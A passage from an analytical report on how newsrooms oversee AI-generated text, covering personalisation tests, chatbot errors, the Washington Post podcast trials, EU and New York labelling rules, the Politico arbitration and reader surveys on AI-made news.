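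This is a good result for the Times, with two qualifications. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes around 2017. The data also include only the comments that the Times published, so the quality measures might not have changed even if the new system had begun to reject twice as many fair comments. The Financial Times has had a similar experience. *Journalism.co.uk*'s *Keeping the conversation clean* reports that readers noticed more civility and that there were no significant complaints about unfair rejections, but people whose comments never appear may leave without complaining.

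Editors also seem to have stayed cautious about which stories they opened to comments, although they had a tool that could handle more abuse. That may be sensible, because keeping comments closed on a report about a terrorist attack prevents a nasty argument more reliably than moderating them.

What counts as a moderation mistake depends partly on who is judging. Barnoy (2026), in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, showed 863 registered users real uncivil comments from a US publisher's site. The users would have published about two-thirds of the comments. Their decisions were closer to the AI system's decisions to publish or hold comments than to the professional moderators' final decisions, and the disagreement was especially marked over hate speech. A moderator who overrules the software may therefore be correcting an error or applying a stricter standard than the site's readers would. Barnoy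 doesn't treat the users', the AI system's or the moderators' decisions as the correct ones. An outlet has to choose a standard before it can calculate an error rate, and it should tell commenters what the standard is, because otherwise they will have no basis for an appeal.

### One story, many versions

For *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 media professionals in Germany, China and Malaysia about having AI adapt stories for different audiences. Most were willing to let software change a story's form, such as its length, language or tone, as long as journalists kept control of its meaning.

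However, changing the form of a text can also change its meaning. A producer at a German public broadcaster pointed out that "they opened their shops again" is neutral, while "they could open their shops again" suggests that something had prevented them. An editor might catch that in one version, but a manager at another broadcaster said nobody could read through a thousand.

To see what gets lost, Yu and colleagues had four language models rewrite 12 news articles for five audiences, including young people on social media, older radio listeners and specialists. The models produced 480 versions, half from instructions that only asked for an adaptation and half from instructions that also told them not to change the story's facts, attributions or balance. A researcher and a journalist had identified two to four pieces of information in each article that a reader needed to understand it.

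All the versions kept the main idea, but only about three-quarters of the essential information, from 71% for the worst model to 80% for the best. Instructing the models to preserve meaning raised the share by three to nine percentage points. If a story has three essential facts and each independently has a 75% chance of being kept, only 42% of versions will contain all three.

Different readers also lost different things. For each pair of versions, Yu and colleagues calculated

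distance = 1 − (essential facts in both versions ÷ essential facts in at least one)

If one version keeps the first and second facts and another keeps the second and third, they share one fact out of three, so the distance between them is 0.67. The average distance ranged from 0.21 to 0.29, depending on the model. In one case, a German report described a plan to turn empty buildings into affordable housing. The version for people learning German mentioned that safety requirements would stay in force, but the version for young readers left this out. Both were accurate, but an editor who had approved the original would have had no reason to expect that some readers would be left worried about safety.

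The versions had to be 120 to 180 words long, in English or German, but two to four facts fit easily into 150 words. Three of the four models were small or built for speed, so the best current ones may do better. The test did not include journalists writing to the same length, who would also have cut things, so it does not show whether software does worse than they would. It does support the claim that approving the original does not guarantee what the versions will contain.

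Yu and colleagues also argue that a reporter can check everything an AI research tool returns and still miss a source it didn't find. They asked three AI systems for the expiry date and volume of a German factory's permit to extract groundwater, which the investigative newsroom Correctiv had reported on. Two could not find the figures. The third, Gemini 3, answered 2040 and 450,000 cubic metres a year. All three gave the correct figures, 2042 and 1.3 million, once they had the article's web address. A reporter would probably have caught Gemini's mistake by looking for a source, but might have concluded from the other two responses that the figures weren't public.

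Yu and colleagues did not compare the AI systems with an ordinary search engine, so they can't say which misses more. But a reporter looking at a page of search results can see that there are other sources further down, whereas a written answer shows only the ones the system used. One journalist in China asked a tool about a subject she had covered before and got back only her own articles. She could recognise the problem because she had written them. A colleague new to the subject would have seen several relevant reports and perhaps felt well informed.

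The interviewees mostly treated such gaps as problems that better prompts could fix. Yu and colleagues want newsrooms to review the standing instructions and settings that reporters use, and to compare what different tools find for the same task. A newsroom could make this comparison with little effort by checking whether each tool finds the documents that mattered in 20 old investigations. But it can't review tools it doesn't know about. An editor at a German public broadcaster said she might use her own AI assistant at work because the official one did not cover all her needs. A ban on private tools may therefore only hide their use.

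### Press offices and city halls

Companies and governments also choose between approving each message and supervising the system that produces it. In its 2023 guidance on applying its code of ethics to AI, the Public Relations Society of America tells members to check the accuracy of AI-generated material before they use it. This works for a press release, which a client normally has to approve anyway, but not for a chatbot on a company's website, where there is no draft to check.

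In October 2023, New York City launched MyCity, a chatbot for people who run businesses. In March 2024, the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot wrongly told users that employers could take a share of workers' tips, landlords could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, and shops could refuse cash. The city had said that the answers drew on its own official pages, so using trustworthy sources was not enough to prevent errors. The Markup's reporters found the errors by asking ordinary questions. A city lawyer could have found them before the launch by testing 50 such questions, and the city could then have set the chatbot to answer any question about legal duties with a link to the relevant page. The city kept the chatbot online and strengthened its warning.

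### Tests that can stop a release

The Washington Post tested "Your Personal Podcast" before releasing it in December 2025. The product turns the paper's journalism into an AI-generated audio programme for each listener. *‘Iterate through’* (Tani, 2025) reports the results of three rounds of internal tests, in which staff judged whether scripts were fit to publish. Between 68% and 84% of the scripts failed. According to the review, more small changes to the prompts were unlikely to help much. The product team still recommended releasing the podcast, with a label saying it was a work in progress.

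Staff then found invented and misattributed quotations, and passages that presented a source's opinion as the paper's own. A spokesperson replied that this was a beta version and that digital products develop in this way. The testers had also been told to fail a script when in doubt. But even in the best round fewer than a third of the scripts passed, and the Post would probably not have hired a reporter with that record on the promise of improvement. NPR's *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* (2025) notes that the app advised listeners to check the podcast against its source material, which people cannot easily do if they are listening while driving.

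A test replaces an editor's approval only if failing it prevents the release. The newsroom should therefore set the pass mark before anyone sees the results, and give the release decision to someone who isn't responsible for the launch date. It should repeat the test whenever the model, instructions or sources change.

For personalised versions, the check can cover every item. An editor can't read a thousand versions of a story, but when she approves the original she could mark three facts that each version has to keep, and software could look for them before a reader sees the text. The software that Yu and colleagues used for this agreed with human judgments in 91% of 103 cases, after they had adjusted it on those same cases. That is not good enough to trust blindly, but if a version fails, the reader can get the original instead, so a false alarm does little harm. The check would not catch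 an invented quotation, so the system also needs a rule that any words in quotation marks must appear in the original.

A chatbot has no approved original to fall back on, so limits on what it answers are more important. When a question falls outside its sources, the safest reply is to decline and refer the user to a person. Tests should include questions the chatbot should refuse, and count any answer to them as a failure, even if it is correct.

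When something goes wrong, an editor needs a log of the reader's question, the passages the system found, the answer it gave, and the versions of the model and database. She can then tell whether the source was out of date or the model misstated it, and search for other people who got the same answer. She may not be able to contact them, though. Factchequeado says that Chat Migrante stores no personal data, and a list of phone numbers belonging to people with immigration problems would be dangerous to keep. The chatbot could still store questions and answers without names or numbers, and show a correction to the next person who asks. But anyone who had already received the wrong answer would see the correction only if they came back.

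## Who answers for automated text: law, press codes and labour agreements

A good log lets an editor trace how a false answer reached a reader. Who is responsible for that answer depends on the law, press codes and, in some newsrooms, a union contract, and these treat human review differently. A European publisher that properly checks its AI-written news can leave off the label that EU law otherwise requires. A bill awaiting a decision by New York's governor could require a label even if an editor had carefully checked the story. At Politico, journalists used their contract to get two AI products shut down because nobody had edited the products' output.

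### The European duty to label

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires an organisation that publishes text "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest" to disclose if it generated or altered the text with AI. The organisation is exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

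This duty has applied since August 2, 2026. The EU amended the Act in July, but the law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the amendment affects only one of Article 50's duties, the machine-readable marking of AI output. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, companies whose systems were already on the market had until December 2 to add those marks. Publishers got no extra time, though they don't have to label text they generated before August 2. National authorities handle most enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

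The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) came out 13 days before the duty began. They do not bind the courts, but they are the best available guide to what the terms mean. Text counts as published if a fairly large number of unrelated people can read it, even behind a paywall. Matters of public interest include politics, the courts, health and finance. An AI summary of an article about a town council's decision is therefore covered. A report on a local football club's bankruptcy is probably covered too, though a routine match report probably isn't.

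A news summary that a chatbot writes for one user does not count as published, so this duty does not cover most chatbot answers. The chatbot's provider must still make sure users know they are dealing with AI.

Template software is probably exempt too. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their output, and its recitals exclude programs that only carry out rules people have written. The earnings stories that AP began publishing in 2014 without anyone reading them first would need no label, but the same stories written by a language model would. This distinction makes some sense because an editor can check a template in advance.

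The duty also applies to press offices. A listed company that uses AI to rewrite a report for investors has to label it or have someone qualified review it, but the rule does not cover most advertisements and product descriptions. The organisation is always responsible for the label, not the employees or freelancers who work under its control. This duty, at least, therefore does not make a night editor a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely control.

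### Three newsrooms under the test

The European Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of a text's substance, including at least fact-checking, by someone who knows the subject. Editorial control means that a responsible editor has the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses that authority. Spell-checking, automated review, a written policy or cursory approval is not enough.

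When an editor approves every story, the stories need no label if she compares each AI draft with the company's announcement and the publisher accepts responsibility. But an editor who approves 300 stories in a four-hour shift has 48 seconds for each, hardly enough time to find the announcement. Veronika Macurova Krizova warns that it is easy not to open an AI tool's source snippets, and an editor who leaves them closed may have approved a story without reviewing it in the Commission's sense. It is also unclear how many facts she has to check. If an article makes 60 claims and she verifies the ten that could hurt someone, she has engaged with its substance, but a strict authority might want more.

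In the second newsroom, an editor reads a tenth of the stories before publication, and those stories can qualify. For the rest, the publisher's best argument is that the law offers editorial control as an alternative to human review, which would be pointless if both meant reading every item. An editor who can reject a whole batch because of what she finds in a sample has some control over that batch.

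However, she cannot reject a story for its content if she doesn't know what it contains. It is safer to assume that the unread stories need a label. Sampling stories after publication helps even less, because the EU's code of practice on AI-generated content expects review before publication.

In the third newsroom, a publisher only writes the rules, which is roughly how Redazione Zero works. Its publisher accepts responsibility for the results, so the site seems to meet the second condition, but rules and automated checks do not meet the first. It therefore has to label its articles on matters of public interest. Labelling probably makes little difference to the site, because it already presents itself as AI-run.

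An approval also lapses if software substantively changes the text afterwards. When a journalist approves a story and a model then rewrites it for five audiences, as in the tests by Yu and colleagues, each version needs its own review or a label.

### Records that nobody has to keep

Publishers can use the voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission. Those that don't sign have to prove by other means that their measures are adequate.

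An early draft would have required publishers seeking the exemption to record the date of each approval and keep a reference to the final text. In *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act* (2026), the Swedish Union of Journalists and the Norwegian Union of Journalists called this an unacceptable duty to document editorial work. They argued that it would allow indirect government oversight of editorial decisions in two countries whose constitutions protect press freedom. They wanted the law to presume that media with a legally responsible editor already exercise control.

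Media companies got most of what they asked for. Munch (2026) reports in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that they can rely on their existing editorial procedures. Other signatories to the code need a policy that identifies who is responsible and outlines the staff and steps they use for review, but even they don't have to document individual reviews.

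This protects newsrooms from officials, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether an editor checked a story carefully or just clicked to approve it. The rejected records would not have solved that problem, because an approval date doesn't show whether the editor read the story. A publisher's own software probably stores approval times anyway. It would be sensible to keep them, along with the sources the editor opened, for internal audits and any later lawsuit.

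Publishers have reasons besides the label to take review seriously. The law firm Taylor Wessing points out that whoever takes editorial control also takes on legal responsibility for the content. Review may also help an outlet qualify for protection under Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act, which generally requires the largest online platforms to give recognised media outlets their reasons and a chance to reply before restricting their content. To qualify, an outlet must declare that it does not provide AI-generated content without human review or editorial control, which a fully automated site cannot truthfully do.

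### The stricter duty that mostly misses newsrooms

Article 14 of the AI Act sets a much more demanding standard of human oversight. It requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, override their output and stop them. It also explicitly mentions automation bias. An editor with those tools would be better able to oversee automated text than most of the editors described so far.

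But Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and the Act's list of these covers areas such as policing, education, credit and border control. The list does not include writing or recommending news, though it does include systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. A recommender that ranks campaign news may affect votes, but that is not normally its purpose.

A newsroom is most likely to come under Article 14 as an employer. AI that screens job applicants or monitors and evaluates staff is generally high-risk, so a system that scored reporters' performance could qualify even though the one that writes the stories does not. The July amendment postponed the duties for these systems until December 2027.

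### What press codes add

Press codes reach much of what the AI Act leaves out, though with weaker penalties. Three of them place responsibility in different ways:

| Code | What it asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe guidelines on AI in journalism (2023) | Editorial oversight of AI output and of the process behind it, with questions to put to suppliers | How much output an editor must read |
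| Paris Charter on AI and Journalism (2023), which Reporters Without Borders initiated | Independent evaluation of AI systems before use, people with assigned responsibilities, and the ability to switch a system off | Who pays for the evaluation, and what a system must score to pass |
| German Press Council's code | Newsrooms answer for everything they publish, including AI-generated content | How they should prevent errors |

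The German rule is the simplest and perhaps the fairest to readers, because a publisher cannot reduce its responsibility by reviewing less. But it works mainly after something has gone wrong, and the council's strongest sanction is a public reprimand. The Council of Europe and the Paris Charter aim to prevent errors, so they would be more useful to a newsroom choosing a system. The Washington Post's podcast, for example, would have had trouble meeting the Charter's requirement for an independent evaluation, because the team that wanted to release it also made the recommendation after the failed tests.

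None of the three requires an editor to read every item. A newsroom that publishes automated weather reports with a human over the loop could comply with all of them if it tested the system, put someone in charge and corrected its mistakes.

### New York's bill

In the United States, New York has come closest to a law on AI in newsrooms. A February 2026 version of its FAIR News Act would have required a human employee with editorial control to review AI-created news before publication, according to the sponsors' announcement on the New York State Senate website. The legislature dropped that requirement, and the final bill deals only with labels. According to the Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026), the bill passed the Senate 53 to 7 and the Assembly 130 to 1.

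As of early December, Governor Kathy Hochul had not announced a decision. She has until December 31, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists*. The law would take effect 60 days after she signed it.

The text of the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) requires a conspicuous label on news content "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" with generative AI. It covers anything accessible in New York, so almost any news site would have to comply. Content eligible for copyright registration is exempt.

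That exemption makes the bill work very differently from the European rule. American copyright protects only what a human has authored, and checking a text is not authorship. Suppose a model writes a story about a council budget:

| What a person does | Label under the EU rule | Label under the New York bill |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every fact and changes nothing | No | Probably |
| Rewrites most of it without checking the facts | Yes | Probably not |
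| Reads one such story in ten before publication and changes nothing | Probably, on the other nine | Probably, on all ten |
| Only writes the system's rules | Yes | Probably |

The second row is the worrying one because an editor who improves the prose but leaves a false figure in place could exempt the story from labelling. The exemption might also be much wider than its sponsors intended, because a person can register a partly AI-generated work and claim only the human part. A publisher could argue that one original paragraph at the top is enough to exempt the whole story.

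Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that the bill would force news organisations to take a position in a public controversy about AI. He also worried that courts could issue injunctions against outlets that don't comply. Hilke Schellmann, who teaches journalism at New York University, said nobody knows what "substantially" means in daily work. Correcting grammar is presumably fine, but it is unclear whether an AI-written outline would count.

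The R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) argues that the bill's burden would fall hardest on the smallest outlets. The penalties support this, since a court could impose $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one. The bill does not specify whether each unlabelled story is a separate offence, but if it is, 100 of them would cost an outlet $496,000, enough to close many local sites.

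Hochul's recent decisions only hint at what she will do with the FAIR News Act. She signed a law that makes advertisers label AI-generated performers, but advertising has weaker constitutional protection than news. In November she vetoed a bill that would have made AI platforms warn users about inaccurate output. She called that bill "inflexible" and saw possible constitutional problems, Campbell (2026) reports in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*. It too had passed almost unanimously, so the FAIR News Act's large majorities may not prevent a veto.

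### Libel and the story nobody read

American publishers already answer for false and damaging statements under libel law, whether a person or a program wrote them. The law that shields websites from liability for what their users post probably won't help, because an automated story comes from the publisher's own system, not from a user. But a person who sues also has to show that the publisher was at fault, and human review matters to that question.

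A private person usually has to prove at least negligence, meaning that the publisher took less than reasonable care. If software names the wrong man in a report of a conviction, his lawyer will ask why nobody checked the name against the court record. A publisher that read only one report in ten, or none, would struggle to answer, though reading so few might well be reasonable for reports of restaurant openings.

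Public officials and other public figures have to prove "actual malice", a standard that the Supreme Court set in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). This means that the publisher knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about its truth. Automation could make some of these cases harder to win, because a publisher may have had no such doubts if nobody read the story before publication. But the Court held in 1989 that purposeful avoidance of the truth can count as actual malice, so a publisher that ignored repeated warnings that its system invents crimes might still lose.

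This gives publishers a reason not to measure their errors. Suppose a newsroom plants mistakes in its queue and learns that 2% of its automated court reports accuse the wrong person. If it goes on publishing them unread, a plaintiff can use the test against it, while a rival that never tested can say it didn't know about the errors. A newsroom that tests and then fixes the problem is in the best position, because it has evidence of care. Even so, a cautious lawyer may advise against testing.

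Courts have decided few cases about AI. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025 after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist did not believe the claim and never published it, and the court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that its output could be wrong. A news site would find it harder to rely on such warnings because people come to it for facts.

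### The Politico arbitration

Most of these rules affect journalists only indirectly. A union contract can give them a right to object before a product appears. The PEN Guild, the union at Politico and its sister publication E&E News, secured such a contract in 2024. According to the NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the company must give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces AI that would materially affect people's duties or could lead to layoffs. The contract also requires any AI used in newsgathering to meet Politico's ethical standards and include human oversight.

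The dispute concerned two products. Live Summaries posted AI-written coverage of the 2024 Democratic convention and vice-presidential debate near the top of the homepage. The summaries bypassed the normal publishing system, and no one edited them. They contained factual errors and lacked context, but Politico did not correct them. The second product, Capitol AI Report-Builder, let subscribers to Politico's professional service generate 500-word policy reports that cited its journalists' work, and no editor saw these reports either.

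TokenRing (2025), a syndicated release and a weaker source than the others, describes some of the errors the union alleged. The union said the report tool had invented lobbying causes for a nonexistent "Basket Weavers Guild" and treated *Roe v. Wade*, the abortion ruling the Supreme Court overturned in 2022, as current law. Politico argued that the tool fell outside the newsroom and the contract because engineers had built it.

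The union filed its first grievance in August 2024, and an arbitrator heard the case on July 11, 2025. On November 26 he ruled that Politico had broken the contract with both products by giving no notice, not bargaining and providing no human oversight. He wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". The NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* reports that, after months of talks over a remedy, the company agreed in May 2026 to shut down the report tool and not to revive the summaries.

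The most important part of the ruling is probably the rejection of Politico's defence. The company could not avoid its editorial promises by having engineers publish the text. Many of the systems that put news in front of readers belong to product teams, so a contract that covered only the newsroom would miss most of them.

The contract also restricted Politico more than the AI Act would have. Under the Act, Politico could have kept Live Summaries by adding a label. The report tool might have needed no label, since each report went to the subscriber who asked for it.

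Still, the ruling binds only Politico and rests on the wording of one agreement. It does not settle what "human oversight" requires when software writes a report on demand and nobody can read it first. Politico might have argued that tests before release, a log and regular samples were enough, but the arbitrator found no editorial review. The process was also slow. If the report tool launched in March 2025, as TokenRing reports, subscribers could have used it for about 14 months before Politico agreed to close it.

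### Unions that want opposite things from the law

The ruling became public as American unions began a wider campaign. *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'* (Ponsford, 2025) describes the launch of "News Not Slop", which seeks AI safeguards at newsrooms across the country. In May 2026 the NewsGuild endorsed New York's bill alongside unions for writers, actors and directors. The NewsGuild's president, Jon Schleuss, argues that newsrooms can change their own AI guidelines at will and that nobody can enforce them.

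The Swedish and Norwegian unions spent the same year trying to keep regulators out of editorial decisions. Both positions make sense given each country's rules. Swedish and Norwegian law already makes a named editor answer for what a publication prints, while American reporters often have only a company policy to rely on, unless their union has negotiated something better. Only about one in six journalists at US news outlets belonged to a union as of 2022, and a further 41% said they would join one if they could, according to a Pew survey cited by the Columbia Journalism Review.

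A contract would not help the Italian journalists' union that wants We-News shut, because the site has no journalists to sign one.

### Should the law require review?

The best argument for making human review compulsory is that an AI label does not protect the person in the story. If an article wrongly reports that a teacher has a conviction for assault, the label may make some readers doubt it, but her neighbours will still have read it. A legal duty to review would also give editors something to cite when they ask for more time or staff.

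The argument against it is that a law can require approval much more easily than attention. An exemption for reviewed text, such as the EU's, has the same weakness. Suppose a proper check costs $10 a story, a label costs $3 in lost revenue and a one-click approval costs 20 cents. An honest publisher will choose the label over the check. A dishonest one will approve the story without checking it, leave off the label and save $2.80 a story, or $84,000 a year on 30,000 stories. If it has a 1% chance of getting caught each year, the fine would have to be $8.4 million to offset the saving. That is within the EU's limits for a large company, but an authority is unlikely to impose it on a small news site.

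Token approval also leaves readers worse off than no approval, because it removes the label without correcting the errors. Yu and colleagues consider even a conscientious editor's approval weak evidence of control, because the editor is responsible for an AI tool's choice of sources but cannot inspect it.

A narrower duty would avoid some of this. The law could require a substantive check only for stories that accuse an identifiable person of wrongdoing, where review is most clearly worth the time, and let publishers choose between review and a label for the rest. With fewer stories to check, editors would have less reason to approve them without reading.

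The exemption could also depend on evidence that review works. A publisher that wanted to leave off the label would plant errors in its queue and show how many its editors caught. To meet the Nordic unions' objection, it could show the results to a press council instead of a state authority. Publishers would need some assurance that plaintiffs could not use an honest test against them, and press councils would need people who can judge the results. Many new automated sites don't belong to a press council, so they would have to join one or keep the label.

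## How readers respond to different levels of human control

The European exemption treats an editor's review as a substitute for an AI label, but readers may not agree. *More Human or More AI?* (Kusters, Prajod and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people wanted to know about AI's role in a text even when a person had reviewed it. Readers' other preferences are harder to establish because their survey answers don't closely match their reactions to finished stories.

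### What people say they want

The most recent large survey, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), covers Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the UK and the US. YouGov questioned about 2,000 people online in each country between August 14 and September 28, according to fg-zettelkasten's notes on the *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026). On average, 67% were comfortable with human-made news. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*, gives the figures for AI: 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, and 19% if humans provided some oversight. (AI drafted that article and Abu-Fadel edited it, so it is roughly the kind of news that 19% accept.)

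Coats (2026) notes in *Audiences Still Want Humans Behind the News, Reuters Finds* that the 12% figure has not changed since 2024. Over the same period, weekly use of AI tools such as ChatGPT rose from 18% to 51% in the six countries with earlier figures. So far, wider use of AI has not made the public more willing to let it produce the news.

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries (Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US). Only 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, compared with 21% for news made mostly by AI with some human oversight, 43% for news made mostly by a human with some help from AI, and 62% for news made entirely by a human journalist. People seem to care much more about who makes the news than about whether somebody checks it. Comfort rose by nine percentage points when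 human oversight was added to AI-made news, by another 22 when a human did most of the work, and by another 19 when AI wasn't used at all.

The drop from 21% to 19% a year later probably means nothing, since the researchers disregard differences of two points or less.

The phrase "some human oversight" fits both Journal Métro, where an editor verifies every draft, and Redazione Zero, where nobody does. A respondent thinking of either one would have given the same answer, so the survey can't show whether the public prefers a human in the loop to a human over the loop. To find out, researchers would have to describe the two arrangements and ask about each.

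Readers' comfort with AI also depends on the task. In 2025, 55% of respondents were comfortable with AI correcting spelling and grammar, 53% with translation and 41% with writing a headline. Only 30% were comfortable with AI rewriting an article for different people, which some publishers see as a service to readers, and 19% with an artificial presenter or author. People are also more comfortable with AI in arts and lifestyle coverage than in politics, and the 2026 survey found especially strong discomfort with AI-made commentary and opinion.

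The researchers also asked in 2025 how news made mostly by AI, with some human oversight, would compare with news made entirely by a journalist. More respondents expected the AI-made news to be cheaper to produce than expected it to be more expensive, by 39 percentage points. More also expected it to be less trustworthy than expected it to be more trustworthy, by 19 points, even though they knew a human would oversee it. According to the Reuters Institute, people think AI will mainly benefit publishers.

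### Who believes that journalists check

Oversight may add so little comfort partly because many people doubt it happens. In 2025, 33% thought journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it, about the same share as in 2024. The figure was 44% in Argentina and 42% in Japan, but only 25% in the UK. Denmark had the largest rise, six points in a year, which the Reuters Institute thinks may reflect Danish publishers' efforts to promote their responsible use of AI.

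Hardly any respondents have seen a newsroom at work, so their answers mostly reflect what they think of the media. Among people who strongly trust the news in their country, 57% believed human checks were routine, compared with 19% of those who strongly distrust it. Telling distrustful readers that a human is in the loop is unlikely to reassure them much, because the assurance comes from the media they distrust.

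The public's doubts are also fairly reasonable. Nobody knows how often journalists check AI output, and even people who do check miss many errors. A respondent who thinks checks happen "sometimes" may well be more accurate than one who thinks they always happen.

Argentina and Japan, where more people believe in the checks, also have smaller gaps in comfort between human-made and AI-made news. But respondents in these two countries are more positive about AI in general, which could explain both results, so convincing people of the checks would not necessarily make them comfortable with AI-made news. In Denmark, more people have come to believe in the checks, yet the country has one of the widest comfort gaps.

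### Fourteen stories, three ways to make a video

Surveys measure reactions to a description. In *Audience evaluations of news videos made with various levels of automation*, Thurman, Stares and Koliska (2024) measured reactions to actual news by showing short videos to a socially and demographically representative sample of 4,200 online news consumers in the UK. The videos covered 14 stories, on subjects such as Donald Trump, Elon Musk and the Wimbledon tennis championships. Each story had three versions, and about 100 people saw each version.

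Hook explains in *Why video journalism is not ready to ditch its editors* how the three kinds of video were made. The human-made videos came from the news agency PA. For the highly automated ones, the researchers fed PA's captions to Wibbitz, a program that searched media databases for matching clips and pictures. For the partly automated ones, they took Wibbitz's videos and replaced the clips and pictures that did not fit the captions.

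Viewers liked the highly automated videos significantly less than the human-made ones, but there was no significant difference overall between the partly automated and human-made videos. The details make this result more convincing, because the partly automated videos came close to the human-made ones on the qualities that the researchers had edited, such as how varied the pictures were and how well they matched the captions. The gaps were wider for the pace, the transitions between captions, and the sound, which the researchers had not edited. The automated videos had music, while PA's often had real background noise.

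The overall finding of "no significant difference" is unlikely to be due to a small sample. If viewers rate a video from 0 to 10 and about two-thirds of the ratings fall within two points of the average, an experiment with 1,400 viewers for each method can reliably detect a difference of about 0.2 points. For a single story, with 100 viewers per version, it can reliably detect only a difference of about 0.8 points or more. This limit matters because the results varied by story. Viewers rated the automated and human-made videos about Trump very differently, but not those about Musk or 5G. The researchers could not explain why, and some of the variation may be chance.

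The experiment is good evidence that human editing can make an automated video about as likeable as a human-made one. It is weaker evidence for having a human in the loop, because the improvement came from the researchers' changes. If they had approved each Wibbitz video unchanged, viewers would have seen the same video and presumably liked it just as little. The researchers also edited unusually carefully, with no deadline, and a mismatched picture is easier to spot than a wrong date.

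The experiment also did not test automated reporting. PA's journalists wrote the captions, so the software contributed mostly pictures and presentation. Viewers who preferred one version were not choosing the more accurate account of events. Models have also improved since 2024 and should now be much better at matching a picture to a caption, so the penalty for full automation may have shrunk, at least for the faults that the researchers corrected by hand.

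### Labels that credit the editor

Viewers can see for themselves whether a picture fits its caption, but the publisher has to tell them whether an editor checked the facts. Most existing labels do this badly. Kusters and colleagues cite research in which the label "AI-generated" made people less likely to believe and share headlines, because they assumed that no human had taken part. When an editor has carefully checked a text, that assumption is wrong, and an honest label makes readers trust and share the text less than they otherwise would.

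A fuller label might avoid this. The German tabloid Express publishes articles made mostly with AI under the byline Klara Indernach, whose initials match the German abbreviation for AI. According to Simon, in *Neither humans-in-the-loop nor transparency labels will save the news media*, a note beneath these articles discloses the use of AI and names the editor responsible for checking the text. The note is about as informative as a short label can be. The invented byline seems less wise, because few people are comfortable with an artificial author.

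Kusters and colleagues tested more elaborate ways to show what humans and AI each contributed to an article. Ten designers and interface specialists came up with 69 ideas, and the researchers turned four into working prototypes: a written disclosure, a timeline organised by role, a timeline organised by task, and a chatbot with a menu of questions. They showed all four to 32 people in a laboratory, using some articles written mainly by humans and others written mainly by AI. They tracked the participants' eye movements and interviewed them.

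The written disclosure, which is closest to what newspapers use now, was the least effective at explaining how people and AI had worked together. The chatbot gave the most detail, and the timelines gave a clearer overview of the steps. But the timelines also distorted readers' perceptions. The role-based one made AI's contribution seem larger in articles written mainly by humans, while the task-based one made readers see more human involvement in articles written mainly by AI.

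This could happen even if every entry in a timeline is true. Suppose AI writes all 800 words of an article, while a person picks the topic, changes the headline, chooses a photograph and presses "publish". A timeline with one entry for each task would show four human steps and one AI step. A publisher that relies heavily on AI has an obvious reason to prefer that design. A fairer disclosure would state what share of the text AI wrote and whether anyone checked the facts against a source, which are probably the two things readers most want to know.

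With 32 participants, the study can show that people misread a design, but it provides little evidence of how a label affects trust in an ordinary audience. If a label raised the share of readers who trust an article from 50% to 55%, an experiment that showed each person one version would need roughly 1,600 people per group to detect the change reliably.

Outside a laboratory, people also have to notice the label. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that an average of 24% of people in the nine countries had seen a label on AI-made content in the previous week. In the six countries of the 2025 survey, 28% said they saw one at least weekly, although 77% used news every day. The two averages aren't directly comparable, because Argentina and Japan, where about a third of people reported seeing labels daily, weigh more in an average of six countries than in one of nine.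 In the UK, 6% reported seeing labels daily.

The 2026 interviews began 12 days after the EU's labelling requirement took effect, so next year's survey will be a better test of whether the law has made labels more visible, although it will still measure only what people remember seeing.

Readers have to believe a label as well as notice it. Suppose that 40% of an article's readers notice a line saying that an editor checked it, and that the only ones who believe it are the 33% who already think journalists routinely check AI output. About 13% of readers would then both notice and believe the line. The figure would be 23% among people who strongly trust the news and 8% among those who strongly distrust it. These readers already thought that an editor had checked the article, so the line wouldn't change their minds.

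To persuade skeptical readers, a label has to include something they can check. An editor's name and email address help, and links to the documents she used are better. Naming her is useful only if she did the work. After Cleveland.com put a reporter's name on a story she had never seen, readers had good reason to doubt its later bylines.

### Liking a story and accepting how it was made

People can enjoy a video and still object to how the publisher made it, so their responses to the videos don't show that their survey answers were insincere. They may want a person to be answerable for mistakes, or worry about journalists' jobs, and neither concern has much to do with the pace of the captions. *Willingness to Read AI-Generated News Is Not Driven by Their Perceived Quality* (2024) makes a related distinction in its title.

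People also judge different things in the two settings. "News made mostly by AI" may call to mind a report on a war or an election, but the experiment showed people short videos, some about tennis. Survey respondents have time to think about what they approve of, while someone scrolling through a phone decides in a second or two. Simon points out that these snap judgments depend on cues such as pictures, advertising and a familiar brand.

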